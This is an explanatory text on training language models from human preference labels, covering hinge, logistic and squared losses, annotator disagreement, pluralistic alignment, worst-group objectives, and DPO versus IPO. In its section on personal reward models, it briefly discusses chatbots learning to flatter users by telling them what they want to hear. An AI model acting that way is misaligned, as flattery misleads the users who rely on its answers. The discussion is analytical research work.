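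With the hinge loss, training on the pair stops when z reaches 1. By then, the odds in favor of the preferred response have grown by a factor of exp(1/β). The rejected response keeps a real chance if β is 1, but at a β of 0.1 the preferred response becomes nearly certain, so in practice the model may almost never produce the rejected response anyway. The logistic loss also flattens quickly, and at z = 5 its slope is less than 1% of its slope when the model is badly wrong.

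The two losses are the ends of a continuum. Wu and colleagues consider a logistic loss with a margin γ, in which a pair with lead M has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(β(M − γ))). Here β only controls how sharply the weight changes around the margin. A pair 0.5 past the margin has a weight of 38% if β is 1 but only 0.7% if β is 10. As β grows without limit, every pair short of the margin gets full weight and every pair beyond it gets none, as with the hinge loss.

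In one training run by Wu and colleagues, the share of pairs beyond the margin rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. More than half the data was no longer affecting the model, yet the model still reached its best performance. They see this as useful filtering, because the remaining pairs are those the model hasn't yet learned. But a pair may also stay below the margin because its label is wrong, and the hinge loss gives such a pair full weight throughout training.

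### Whether the order is enough

Once a reward model scores the preferred response higher by the required margin, a max-margin loss does not reward a larger gap. Defenders of this approach can say that a larger gap is unnecessary, because a chatbot improves whenever its reward model ranks responses in the right order. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem to this effect in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, a paper mainly about wrong labels.

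Suppose every response has a true reward that nobody can observe directly. Nishimori and colleagues call a learned reward rank-preserving if a response with a higher true reward than another always has a higher learned reward too. They assume that the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward. Under these assumptions, they prove that the optimal policy for any rank-preserving reward has a higher average true reward than the starting model.

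The shorter of their two proofs uses the formula for the optimal policy from the first section. Draw a response at random from the starting model. Let R be its true reward, and let W be its new probability divided by its old one, so that W = exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the learned reward. The average of W is 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. The average true reward under the new model is the average of R × W under the starting model. The improvement is therefore

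average(R × W) − average(R) × average(W),

which is the covariance of R and W. To see that it is positive, draw a second response independently, with values R′ and W′. The covariance equals half the average of (R − R′)(W − W′). If the first response has the higher true reward, it also has the higher learned reward and so the higher W, and the product is positive. The same holds with the roles reversed, and if the true rewards are equal the product is zero. No pair of responses makes a negative contribution and at least one makes a positive one, so the chatbot improves.

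The theorem is valuable because it assumes little about the scores. They needn't predict any vote share, and any increasing transformation of them would do. But they must correctly order every pair with different true rewards. The scoring model of Zhao and colleagues matched about 71% of held-out human labels. Some of the mismatches must come from pairs on which people disagree, so the model's order may be better than that figure suggests, but it is unlikely to be perfect. If a reward model orders nearly every pair correctly but gives its highest score to a harmful response, the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold, and the new model may be worse than the old one.

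The hinge loss also can't guarantee the right order, even with unlimited labels. Nishimori and colleagues state in a second theorem that minimizing any of a broad class of losses gives a rank-preserving reward if the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher true reward. But their proof treats each pair separately, and the differences between three scores aren't independent. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. The majority's order is A, B, C, but the scores that minimize the hinge loss tie A and B at 1, with C at 0. Raising A's score by a small t would lower the loss by 0.02t on the comparison with B but raise it by 0.49t on the comparison with C, where A already leads by 1. The logistic loss does worse here, ranking B above A because B has the higher average vote share.

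Even a perfect order guarantees only that the chatbot improves, not that it becomes as good as it could be. Imagine three equally likely answers to a medical question. One is clear and correct, one is correct but clumsy, and one is dangerous. Their true rewards are 1, 0.9 and −10. If all the labels agree with this order and the model can score each answer freely, the smallest scores that satisfy the margin are one point apart, such as 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the results are as follows:

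| | Starting model | Optimal policy for scores 2, 1, 0 | Optimal policy for true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 33.3% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Correct but clumsy | 33.3% | 24.5% | 47.5% |
| Dangerous | 33.3% | 9.0% | 0.0009% |
| Average true reward | −2.70 | −0.01 | 0.95 |

The max-margin scores improve the chatbot, as the theorem guarantees, but it still gives the dangerous answer about one time in eleven. The margin gives the step from a clear answer to a clumsy one the same importance as the step from a clumsy answer to a dangerous one.

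A defender could lower β. At β = 0.1, the same scores reduce the chance of the dangerous answer to about two in a billion, and whichever response scores higher gets nearly all the probability. But a small β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, so this works best when the model makes very few.

The logistic loss may also fail to learn the right sizes of reward differences, because a vote can be nearly unanimous when a small difference is easy to see, as with the misspelled necklace answer. If the Bradley-Terry model held for these true rewards, about 52% of annotators would prefer the clear answer to the clumsy one and almost all would reject the dangerous one, so enough votes would reveal the large gap.

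The sizes of rewards also affect how quickly a chatbot learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the variance of the reward over the responses that the current language model is likely to give. If those responses all score nearly the same, the rewards give little indication of which to make more probable. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each response, that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than one that gets almost every pair wrong. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters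 support the link between variance and speed.

This is compatible with the theorem of Nishimori and colleagues, which describes the best policy, not how long training takes to approach it. Forcing scores apart by a margin may not prevent the problem, because developers commonly rescale rewards before using them, so a lead of 1 may be large or tiny compared with the spread of the other scores. The margin also applies only to the pairs that annotators labeled, while the variance depends on the responses the chatbot is writing now.

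## The case for keeping annotators' views apart

Developers usually pool everyone's labels before they fit a reward model, whichever loss they use. Supporters of a third view think this pooling is a mistake. If seven people want a short answer and three want a long one, a single score for each answer can't suit both groups, and changing the loss won't help. These supporters think developers should record who gave each label and learn what each person or group prefers.

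### What pooled labels can't show

Two populations can both split evenly between a short answer and a long one for different reasons. In one, everyone is torn and picks at random. In the other, half the people always choose the short answer and half always choose the long one. Once developers remove the annotators' names, the two sets of labels look the same, so any loss leads to the same scores for both populations. But the torn people would be content with either answer, while any single answer would disappoint half of the divided population.

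Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third population, in which people have no preference but the interface makes them choose. They score a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1, and a tie or refusal as 0. Three numbers describe a comparison: the population's average, μ; the persistent disagreement, τ, which is the variance of annotators' personal averages; and the share of ties and refusals, α. Anonymous labels determine μ, because the vote share is (1 + μ)/2, but they are consistent with any τ and α for which α is at most 1 − |μ| and τ is at most 1 − α − μ².

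A seven-to-three split gives μ = 0.4. At least three very different populations could produce it:

| Population | Vote share for the short answer | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the short answer with 70% probability | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick the short answer, 30% always the long one | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick the short answer, 60% have no preference and flip a coin | 70% | 42% | 30% |

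Nobody in the last population prefers the long answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses anonymous labels to distinguish two such populations must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. A developer therefore can't use these labels to decide whether to average out the disagreement, give different people different answers, or ask users what they want.

Developers can get the missing information by asking some annotators the same question twice. The gap between the last two columns equals τ/2, so it measures persistent disagreement. They can find α by adding a "no preference" button. However, the calculation assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, which is wrong if annotators remember their first answer. Persistent disagreement may also be a repeated mistake, such as misreading the instructions every time.

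### When developers can recover hidden types

Asking for the best of three responses also reveals more than asking about pairs. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) compare two populations in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*. In the first, all six rankings of three options are equally common. In the second, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but B is the favorite of a third of the first and of nobody in the second. They also prove that pairs are enough if everyone's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. So a developer who assumes one set of Bradley-Terry scores has already assumed that annotators don't form groups that pairwise comparisons would miss.

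*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) contains the proof, mentioned in an earlier section, that labels on pairs can't identify hidden types of annotator. The proof assumes that each annotator gives only one label, though there may be infinitely many annotators. It also assumes that an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights w differ from person to person, and that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own scores.

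For the proof, suppose half of the annotators have weights w and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −w. If the first half's score difference on some pair is d, the second half's is −d, and the vote share is

½ × 1/(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(d)) = ½,

because the two fractions add up to 1. This holds for every pair and every w, including w = 0, where everyone is indifferent. Even unlimited labels on every possible pair can't show whether there are two opposed camps or none.

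Suppose each annotator now picks a favorite from three responses whose single feature is 1, 0 and −1. If half of the annotators have a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3, only about 5% choose the middle response, compared with 33% if everyone is indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics that generalizes this. With unlimited annotators, one choice from each identifies the whole distribution of weights if each choice is among at least three responses, the features vary freely in a region around zero, annotators' weights are independent of the responses they see, and extreme weights are rare enough.

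The impossibility also disappears if each annotator labels many varied pairs. With n features, a person's choice probabilities on n sufficiently different pairs determine all n weights. But reward models often use thousands of features, so each person would have to provide an unrealistic number of labels.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps, using simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice. When people chose between two phrases, the trained models predicted the preferences of the two opposite types with 52% and 55% accuracy. When people chose among three, accuracy rose to 58% for both types. Models trained with the types already known reached 76% and 77%, so most of the gap remained.

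Pooled comparisons also hide how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, so each loses 1 point of welfare. If each low-income user gains 10 points, mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 1.2 points. If each gains only 2 points, it lowers the average by 0.4. In both cases, 80% of the labels go against mentioning the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank responses by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

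### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers who know people's separate views still have to decide what a chatbot should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could represent more than one set of values.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one response that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. To train such a model, developers could survey people, group similar answers, drop those with too little support, and reward responses for covering the rest. Ordinary preference labels encourage this coverage only if annotators like broad answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement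 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. If developers set the window badly, the model may present weak views as equal to strong ones.

A steerable model answers from a specified viewpoint, such as a culture, a philosophical school or a value. Training it requires data that record the viewpoint and a way to check whether a response reflects it, such as a separate reward model for each viewpoint. Developers must also decide which viewpoints to allow. Broad categories such as nationality can lead the model to produce stereotypes.

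A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so it gives the short necklace answer 70% of the time. This requires survey data or similar data, and a training objective that rewards matching the population. RLHF instead rewards high scores. If the starting model is equally likely to give either necklace answer and the scores fit the 70% vote share, the optimal policy gives the short answer 70% of the time at β = 1, but almost always when β is small. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment methods make models match human populations less well. But matching a population also reproduces harmful opinions if they are common, and someone has to choose the population. A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), argues that for every kind of pluralism, developers should state whether everyone's,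 one country's or a smaller group's judgments define success.

### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the pooled labels but replace the single score with a distribution of scores. In one version of their method, the reward model gives each response a mean m and a spread s. The loss for a label is

−log Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where response 1 is the preferred one and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is Thurstone's law with spreads that may differ. A large spread brings the predicted vote closer to 50–50 for the same difference in means. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores, so the distribution can have two peaks.

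They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which labels were which. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses and how much came from the spread of scores for each response. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with the mixture, so the method had detected the hidden conflict.

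Developers can then rank responses cautiously, by a score near the bottom of each distribution. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and a harmful but useful response has a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 2. The harmful response has the higher mean, but its first percentile is about −4.4, against −1.2 for the refusal. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking by the first percentile cut this to 13% for the fixed-list version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. When the same model ranked responses by their means, the figure was 32%, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking.

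This method still has the identification problem. When annotators split evenly on a pair of responses, equal means fit the labels whatever the spreads are. Comparisons with other responses narrow down the spreads only if the assumed shape of the distribution is right. A wide spread may also mean either that annotators disagree with each other or that they are confused.

### Shared components with personal weights

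If developers know who gave each label, they can learn how each annotator would score a response. Fitting thousands of separate reward models would take too much data, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shares most of the model across annotators. The reward model gives every response several component scores. Each annotator has a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and their score for a response is the weighted sum of its component scores. Training adjusts the components and everyone's weights together. For a new annotator, developers keep the components fixed and fit only that person's weights.

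Suppose there are two components, which happen to reflect brevity and detail. The short necklace answer scores 2 and 0 on them, and the long one scores 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the short answer 1.8 and the long one 0.2. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives them 0.4 and 1.6. (Real components have no such labels, and people may find them hard to interpret.)

Bose and colleagues use the logistic loss, but the method doesn't depend on it. For a label from annotator i, the reward difference is

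zᵢ = wᵢ · [R(preferred response) − R(rejected response)],

where wᵢ is the annotator's list of weights and R a response's list of component scores. A developer can put zᵢ into either the logistic or the hinge loss. *PAL* (2024), which represents each person as a mixture of shared prototypes, leaves the loss open in its algorithm.

Keeping annotators' views apart also removes the contradiction that made the hard-margin problem unsolvable. z is 1.6 for the annotator who prefers brevity and 1.2 for the one who prefers detail, so both labels meet the margin of 1 even though they disagree. Only an annotator whose own labels contradict each other still forces a violation. The choice of loss is therefore separate from the choice to pool labels.

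### Mixtures of groups

Another way to share data is to assume that annotators belong to a few hidden groups. Chidambaram and colleagues train one copy of a language model for each group by alternating between two steps. They first estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, based on how well that group's model predicts the annotator's labels. Then they retrain each copy with DPO, weighting each label by its annotator's probability of belonging to that group, and update the estimated group sizes.

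Suppose there are two equally large groups, and an annotator's labels each have a probability of 0.8 under one group's model and 0.3 under the other's. After one label, the annotator has a 73% probability of belonging to the first group. After three, the probability is 95%, since 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.3³ is 0.027. This calculation needs probabilities, which the logistic loss supplies and the hinge loss doesn't. With the hinge loss, developers could instead assign each annotator to the group whose model least violates that annotator's labels.

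In a test on poll answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, 1,500 simulated users gave 32 labels each. Compared with a single DPO model, the best of the group models was more accurate for Britain (71% against 68%) and Pakistan (77% against 75%) but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Britain was the smallest group, so the method helped slightly where pooling would probably do the most harm. Developers must also choose the number of groups, and the result can depend on the starting guess.

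*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) estimates a participant's mix of eight sets of tastes from information about them, which would allow predictions for someone who has given no labels. Nowak has so far trained the model only on synthetic people.

### Serving the worst-off group

Even with separate reward models, developers must still decide how to train one chatbot for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes maximizing the average reward of whichever group fares worst, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the majority scores the short necklace answer 1 and the long one 0, the minority does the reverse, and the chatbot gives the short answer with probability q. Ignoring the penalty, the majority's average reward is q and the minority's is 1 − q. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5, so the chatbot should give each answer half the time, even though one group is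 larger.

This rule compares the level of one group's scores with another's, but the labels don't determine those levels. If training happened to add 5 to all the majority's scores, the minority would always look worse off, and the rule would make the chatbot always give the long answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest regret instead. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own ideal chatbot minus the reward it gets from the shared one, so the extra 5 points cancel and the answer stays at q = 0.5. In the test with four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model. But regret still depends on the scale of each group's scores. A group with more consistent labels will have larger score differences under the Bradley-Terry model and will therefore count for more.

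### Few labels, one chatbot and the risk of flattery

Personal reward models can learn from a few labels per person if they share components, which weakens the most practical objection to them, that nobody will label enough pairs. Bose and colleagues tested one such method, LoRe, on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. With fewer than four labels from each new person, LoRe predicted those people's other choices with 71% accuracy, against 61% for a single reward model. With 50 labels from each new annotator of Reddit summaries, its lead was between 2 and 6 percentage points. But the shared components can represent a new person's tastes only if the people in the training data had similar ones, so somebody with rare tastes may gain little.

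An accurate reward model may not be enough, either. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) fit a separate Bradley-Terry model for each user and point out that some of these rewards are harder to optimize with reinforcement learning, so some users get worse results even if their preferences are known. Razin and colleagues identified the same problem, but here it affects some users more than others. When a user's reward is hard to optimize, Kim and Choi start training from a policy that already suits a user with an easier one. On simulated robots, this raised average satisfaction to between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the best alternative. The method hasn't been shown to work for chatbots.

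Critics also say someone must eventually combine the views. A company may want one default answer for users it knows nothing about, and the same safety rules apply to everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that the best single policy maximizes the average reward across types of user. Finding this policy requires information about the annotators, so the result doesn't justify pooling. Some researchers would rather repair the single score. *The Sign Estimator* reports that standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way of fitting the score.

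Defenders of separate views reply that pooling labels also combines views, using a rule that few developers chose deliberately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes the rule explicit. It uses LoRe to learn personal reward models, then selects some of them as a jury. A language model writes several candidate answers, each jury member ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers collect a few labels from new people, fit those people's weights on the components already learned, and add the resulting reward models to the jury. People can inspect the votes, see who chose the rule and argue about it. Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated annotators with values from different centuries. Both the jury's membership and the voting rule could change the result substantially, so making the rule explicit doesn't make it easier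 to choose.

The remaining worry is that a chatbot trained on one person's labels will tell that person what they want to hear. Shared components don't prevent this, because if many people prefer flattery, one of the components may well reward it. Sorensen and colleagues would limit steering to an acceptable range of viewpoints, and they distinguish questions with several reasonable answers from those with an answer that can be conclusively verified. A chatbot could then adapt its length, tone or religious outlook to the user, but not its account of the facts. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would go further and show users views they don't share. Under both proposals, someone has to decide which questions have several reasonable answers, and people disagree about that too.

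## What each loss learns from many votes and from one

Developers who pool everyone's labels still have to choose a loss, and that choice determines what a split vote does to the scores. The effect is easiest to see with a single pair of responses, because nothing else then restricts the gap between their scores. (Pairs that share a response do restrict one another, which matters for minority views and comes up again later.)

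### One pair with many votes

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and d the first response's score minus the second's. The reward difference z is then d for every label in favor of the first response and −d for every label against it, so the average loss is

p × loss(d) + (1 − p) × loss(−d).

With the logistic loss, the slope of this average is 1/(1 + exp(−d)) − p, which is the predicted vote share minus the actual one. The average is smallest where the two are equal, at d = log(p/(1 − p)).

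The hinge loss behaves differently. While d is between −1 and 1, neither group's labels have more than the required lead, and the average loss is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 + d) = 1 − (2p − 1)d.

If p is above one half, the average loss falls in a straight line as the gap d grows to 1. At that point the majority's labels reach the margin and stop contributing, but the minority's labels still add to the loss, so the average rises beyond it. The minimum is therefore at d = 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. At exactly 50–50, the line is flat and any gap from −1 to 1 is equally good.

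Some preference methods use the squared loss, (1 − z)², which penalizes leads both above and below 1. The average loss is 1 − 2(2p − 1)d + d², which is smallest at d = 2p − 1.

| Vote share for the first response | Best gap, logistic loss | Best gap, hinge loss | Best gap, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.90 |

One can calculate the vote share from the logistic or squared gap, but a hinge gap of 1 shows only which response the majority preferred.

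### Finding the majority and finding the vote share

All three losses give the majority's choice the higher score. Statisticians call a loss with this property classification-calibrated. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe developed the general theory in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006). A convex loss (one whose graph never bends downward) is classification-calibrated exactly when its slope at z = 0 is negative. The slopes there are −1/2 for the logistic loss, −1 for the hinge loss and −2 for the squared loss.

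The theory also covers models whose loss is close to the minimum but above it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to DPO in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measuring accuracy as the share of labels that agree with the model's ordering. If the model's average logistic loss exceeds the minimum by e, its accuracy is at most √(2e) below the best possible.

Because of the square root, a model can get a close vote wrong with almost no increase in logistic loss. On a 51–49 pair, a model that chooses the wrong side agrees with 49% of labels instead of 51%. If it favors the wrong side only very slightly, its logistic loss is 0.0002 above the minimum and its hinge loss is 0.02 above, a hundred times as much. Training with the hinge loss therefore pushes the model much harder to match the majority on close votes. People who read labels as constraints can count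 this as an advantage, but those who read them as probabilities can reply that the order of two responses matters little when the public is almost evenly divided.

To recover the vote share and not just the majority, a loss must produce a different gap for each share. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, show that the hinge loss doesn't do this over any range of shares. Squaring it, to get max(0, 1 − z)², is enough to produce different gaps over the whole range.

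But squaring the hinge loss gives up one of its advantages, that many labels stop affecting training. In support vector machines trained with the hinge loss on plenty of data, the fraction of examples that still matter approaches twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. If every pair split 95–5, about 10% of the labels would still matter, and if every pair split 70–30, about 60% would. In the 70–30 case, at a gap of 1, the 30% of labels that disagree with the model contribute their full gradient. Majority labels of equal total weight balance them, and the other 40% have no effect. With the squared hinge or logistic loss, every label on a split pair continues to affect training.

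Bartlett and Tewari prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for convex losses. A loss can recover the vote share over some range only if every label within that range continues to affect training. Their compromise adds one third of the squared hinge loss to two thirds of the ordinary hinge loss. With this loss, the best gap is 4p − 2 for a vote share p between 25% and 75%, so a 70% majority gives a gap of 0.8. Any majority of 75% or more gives a gap of 1, so the model can distinguish smaller majorities from one another but not these larger ones.

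### What happens to the chatbot's answers

Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response, and developers then train it on these rewards with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best odds in favor of the first response are exp(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With logistic rewards this equals the odds of the vote raised to the power 1/β. The results for β = 0.1 are as follows:

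| Vote share | Odds with logistic rewards | Odds with hinge rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 70% | 4,800 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 95% | 6 trillion to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

With the hinge rewards, a two-point lead makes the chatbot almost certain to give the leading response. If the 51% comes from only a hundred votes, there is roughly a 40% chance that most of the population prefers the other response, which the chatbot would almost never give.

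The logistic rewards handle this case much better, but they make the chatbot answer in proportion to the vote only when β is 1. At β = 0.1, the chatbot would give the long necklace answer, which 30% of people prefer, about once in 4,800 tries. For majorities above 73%, where the logistic gap exceeds 1, the logistic rewards are the more extreme of the two.

A larger β or a smaller margin would make the hinge rewards less extreme, but every vote split would still lead to the same odds. With β = 1.18, for example, the chatbot would favor the majority's response 70–30 after either a 51% or a 95% vote.

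Real starting models rarely give two responses equal probability. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the new log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus d/β. If the starting model favored the second response by 2 to 1, the rewards from the logistic loss for a 51% vote would still leave that response ahead, by about 1.3 to 1. The rewards from the hinge loss would reverse any starting odds in its favor up to 22,000 to 1.

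Yang and colleagues regard the first outcome as a flaw in DPO. Training can lower the loss while the chatbot still prefers the response that people rejected, so they add a constraint to prevent this. They also acknowledge that RLHF has the same optimum in such cases, and that this optimum is the intended compromise between reward and drift. Whether the outcome is a flaw depends on the size of the majority, because 95% is a good reason to override the starting model's preference and 51% is a poor one.

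Wills and colleagues note that the accuracy DPO improves measures whether the preferred response has become more probable, relative to the other one, than it was under the starting model. The preferred response can still be the less probable of the two.

### One label per pair

The discussion so far has assumed that the vote share is known. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, in practice, preference datasets often contain one label per pair, or at most a few. With one label, the recorded vote share is 100% or 0%, whatever the population thinks.

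For a single label, the logistic loss is lowest at an infinite gap, the hinge loss at any gap of 1 or more, and the squared loss at a gap of exactly 1. These gaps don't depend on how divided the public is. A pair that splits the public 70–30 gets the same label as a unanimous pair 70% of the time, and a label that contradicts the majority the other 30%.

A few more labels help less than one might expect. If 80% of people prefer the first response, four annotators will all choose it 41% of the time, and in those cases the logistic loss will again have no finite minimum.

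If the reward model could set the gap for every pair separately, training on single labels with the logistic loss would produce infinite gaps instead of probabilities. But a real reward model uses the same weights for every pair, so the result depends on whether those weights can fit all the labels at once.

### How logistic training approaches the max-margin solution

Preference data are separable if some setting of the weights gives every preferred response the higher score. Separability is likely in large networks, which often have far more weights than there are labels. On separable data, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, because once every pair is in the right order, doubling the weights doubles every difference in score and lowers the loss further.

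The weights must therefore grow forever, but the order in which a linear model ranks responses depends only on the proportions between them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to those proportions. They studied gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps, the weights are

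w(t) = ŵ × log t + a remainder.

Here ŵ is the solution to the hard-margin problem. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and never grows faster than log log t. As t increases, the first term dominates, so the proportions between the weights approach those of the max-margin solution, even though the objective contains no margin term.

This happens because the pull of a satisfied label shrinks exponentially with its lead. A pair with a lead of 10 pulls on the weights about 22,000 times as hard as a similar pair with a lead of 20. Late in training, nearly all the pull comes from the pairs with the smallest leads, which are the support vectors that determine the hard-margin solution. The limit depends only on the exponential tail of the logistic loss, not on its shape near zero, which reflects how annotators' impressions are assumed to fluctuate.

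An example shows what gets lost on the way. Suppose a reward model scores responses by accuracy and brevity. A hundred labels favor a response that is one point more accurate and equally brief, and a single label favors a response that is one point briefer and equally accurate. The hard-margin solution gives both weights the value 1, because repeating a constraint a hundred times doesn't change it. With the logistic loss, training from zero weights with a step size of 0.01 on the total loss goes roughly like this:

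| Steps | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Ratio | Average loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.0002 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 0.000002 |
| 100 million | 18.4 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 0.00000002 |

At first the hundred labels count for more than the one, but their advantage shrinks as training continues and disappears in the limit. This can change how the model ranks new responses. For example, if one response is a point less accurate than another but 1.2 points briefer, the model still ranks it lower after a million steps, while the max-margin solution ranks it higher.

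Convergence is extremely slow. In this example the ratio would fall to 1.1 only after about 10²² steps. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while for almost every dataset the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that larger steps can speed this up a great deal for the closely related exponential loss, and that training on losses with much heavier tails never converges to the max-margin direction. The theorem describes the limit that training approaches, and ordinary reward-model training stops long before reaching it.

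Well before the limit, predicted probabilities can get worse while the ordering gets better. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The growing weights made the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. A reward model that changed in the same way would order more pairs correctly, but responses it gave a 99% chance of being preferred would be preferred less than 99% of the time.

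The theorem's proof is limited to linear models and some cases in which training changes only one layer of a network. The result also depends on the training algorithm. In a small test, Adam, an optimizer commonly used for language models, separated the data but did not approach the same max-margin solution. A model trained with Adam must still make increasingly extreme predictions for its loss to approach zero.

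### Why the drift penalty loses its force

In DPO, as noted earlier, an infinite gap leaves the rejected response with zero probability at every value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the problem to the logarithm in the Bradley-Terry model. If that model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the drift penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to them as raising it from 50% to 91%.

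When two responses start out equally likely, moving all the probability to one of them adds a drift penalty of only 0.69β. But the reward for doing so is unlimited if the vote is unanimous, and every recorded vote is unanimous when each pair has only one label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected because the reward model usually fits the labels imperfectly. Developers regularize it and stop its training early, so the gaps between its scores stay finite and the drift penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

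Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the vote share itself, which can't exceed 1. For each label, let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The IPO loss is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))².

This is the squared loss from the first table with a target of 1/2 instead of 1 for the reward difference βh. After a unanimous vote on two responses that started out equally likely, the loss is lowest at odds of 148 to 1 if β is 0.1 and 1.6 to 1 if β is 1, so β again controls the drift. After a 70–30 vote with β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at odds of 7.4 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 for DPO.

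"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO on three responses, with one label for each pair and no contradictions among the labels. The model trained with DPO always gave the winning response at every value of β tested, while the one trained with IPO stayed closer to the starting model as β increased. DPO also reduced the probability of any response that never won a comparison to zero. Such responses are common in real data, where most responses appear only once. The test used no language model, so it illustrates the mathematics but doesn't show how much IPO helps in practice.

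IPO also doesn't recover the vote share from single labels. It sets the same target for a pair people disagree on as for a pair they agree on, if the one recorded label is the same. But IPO does limit how far that label can move the chatbot.

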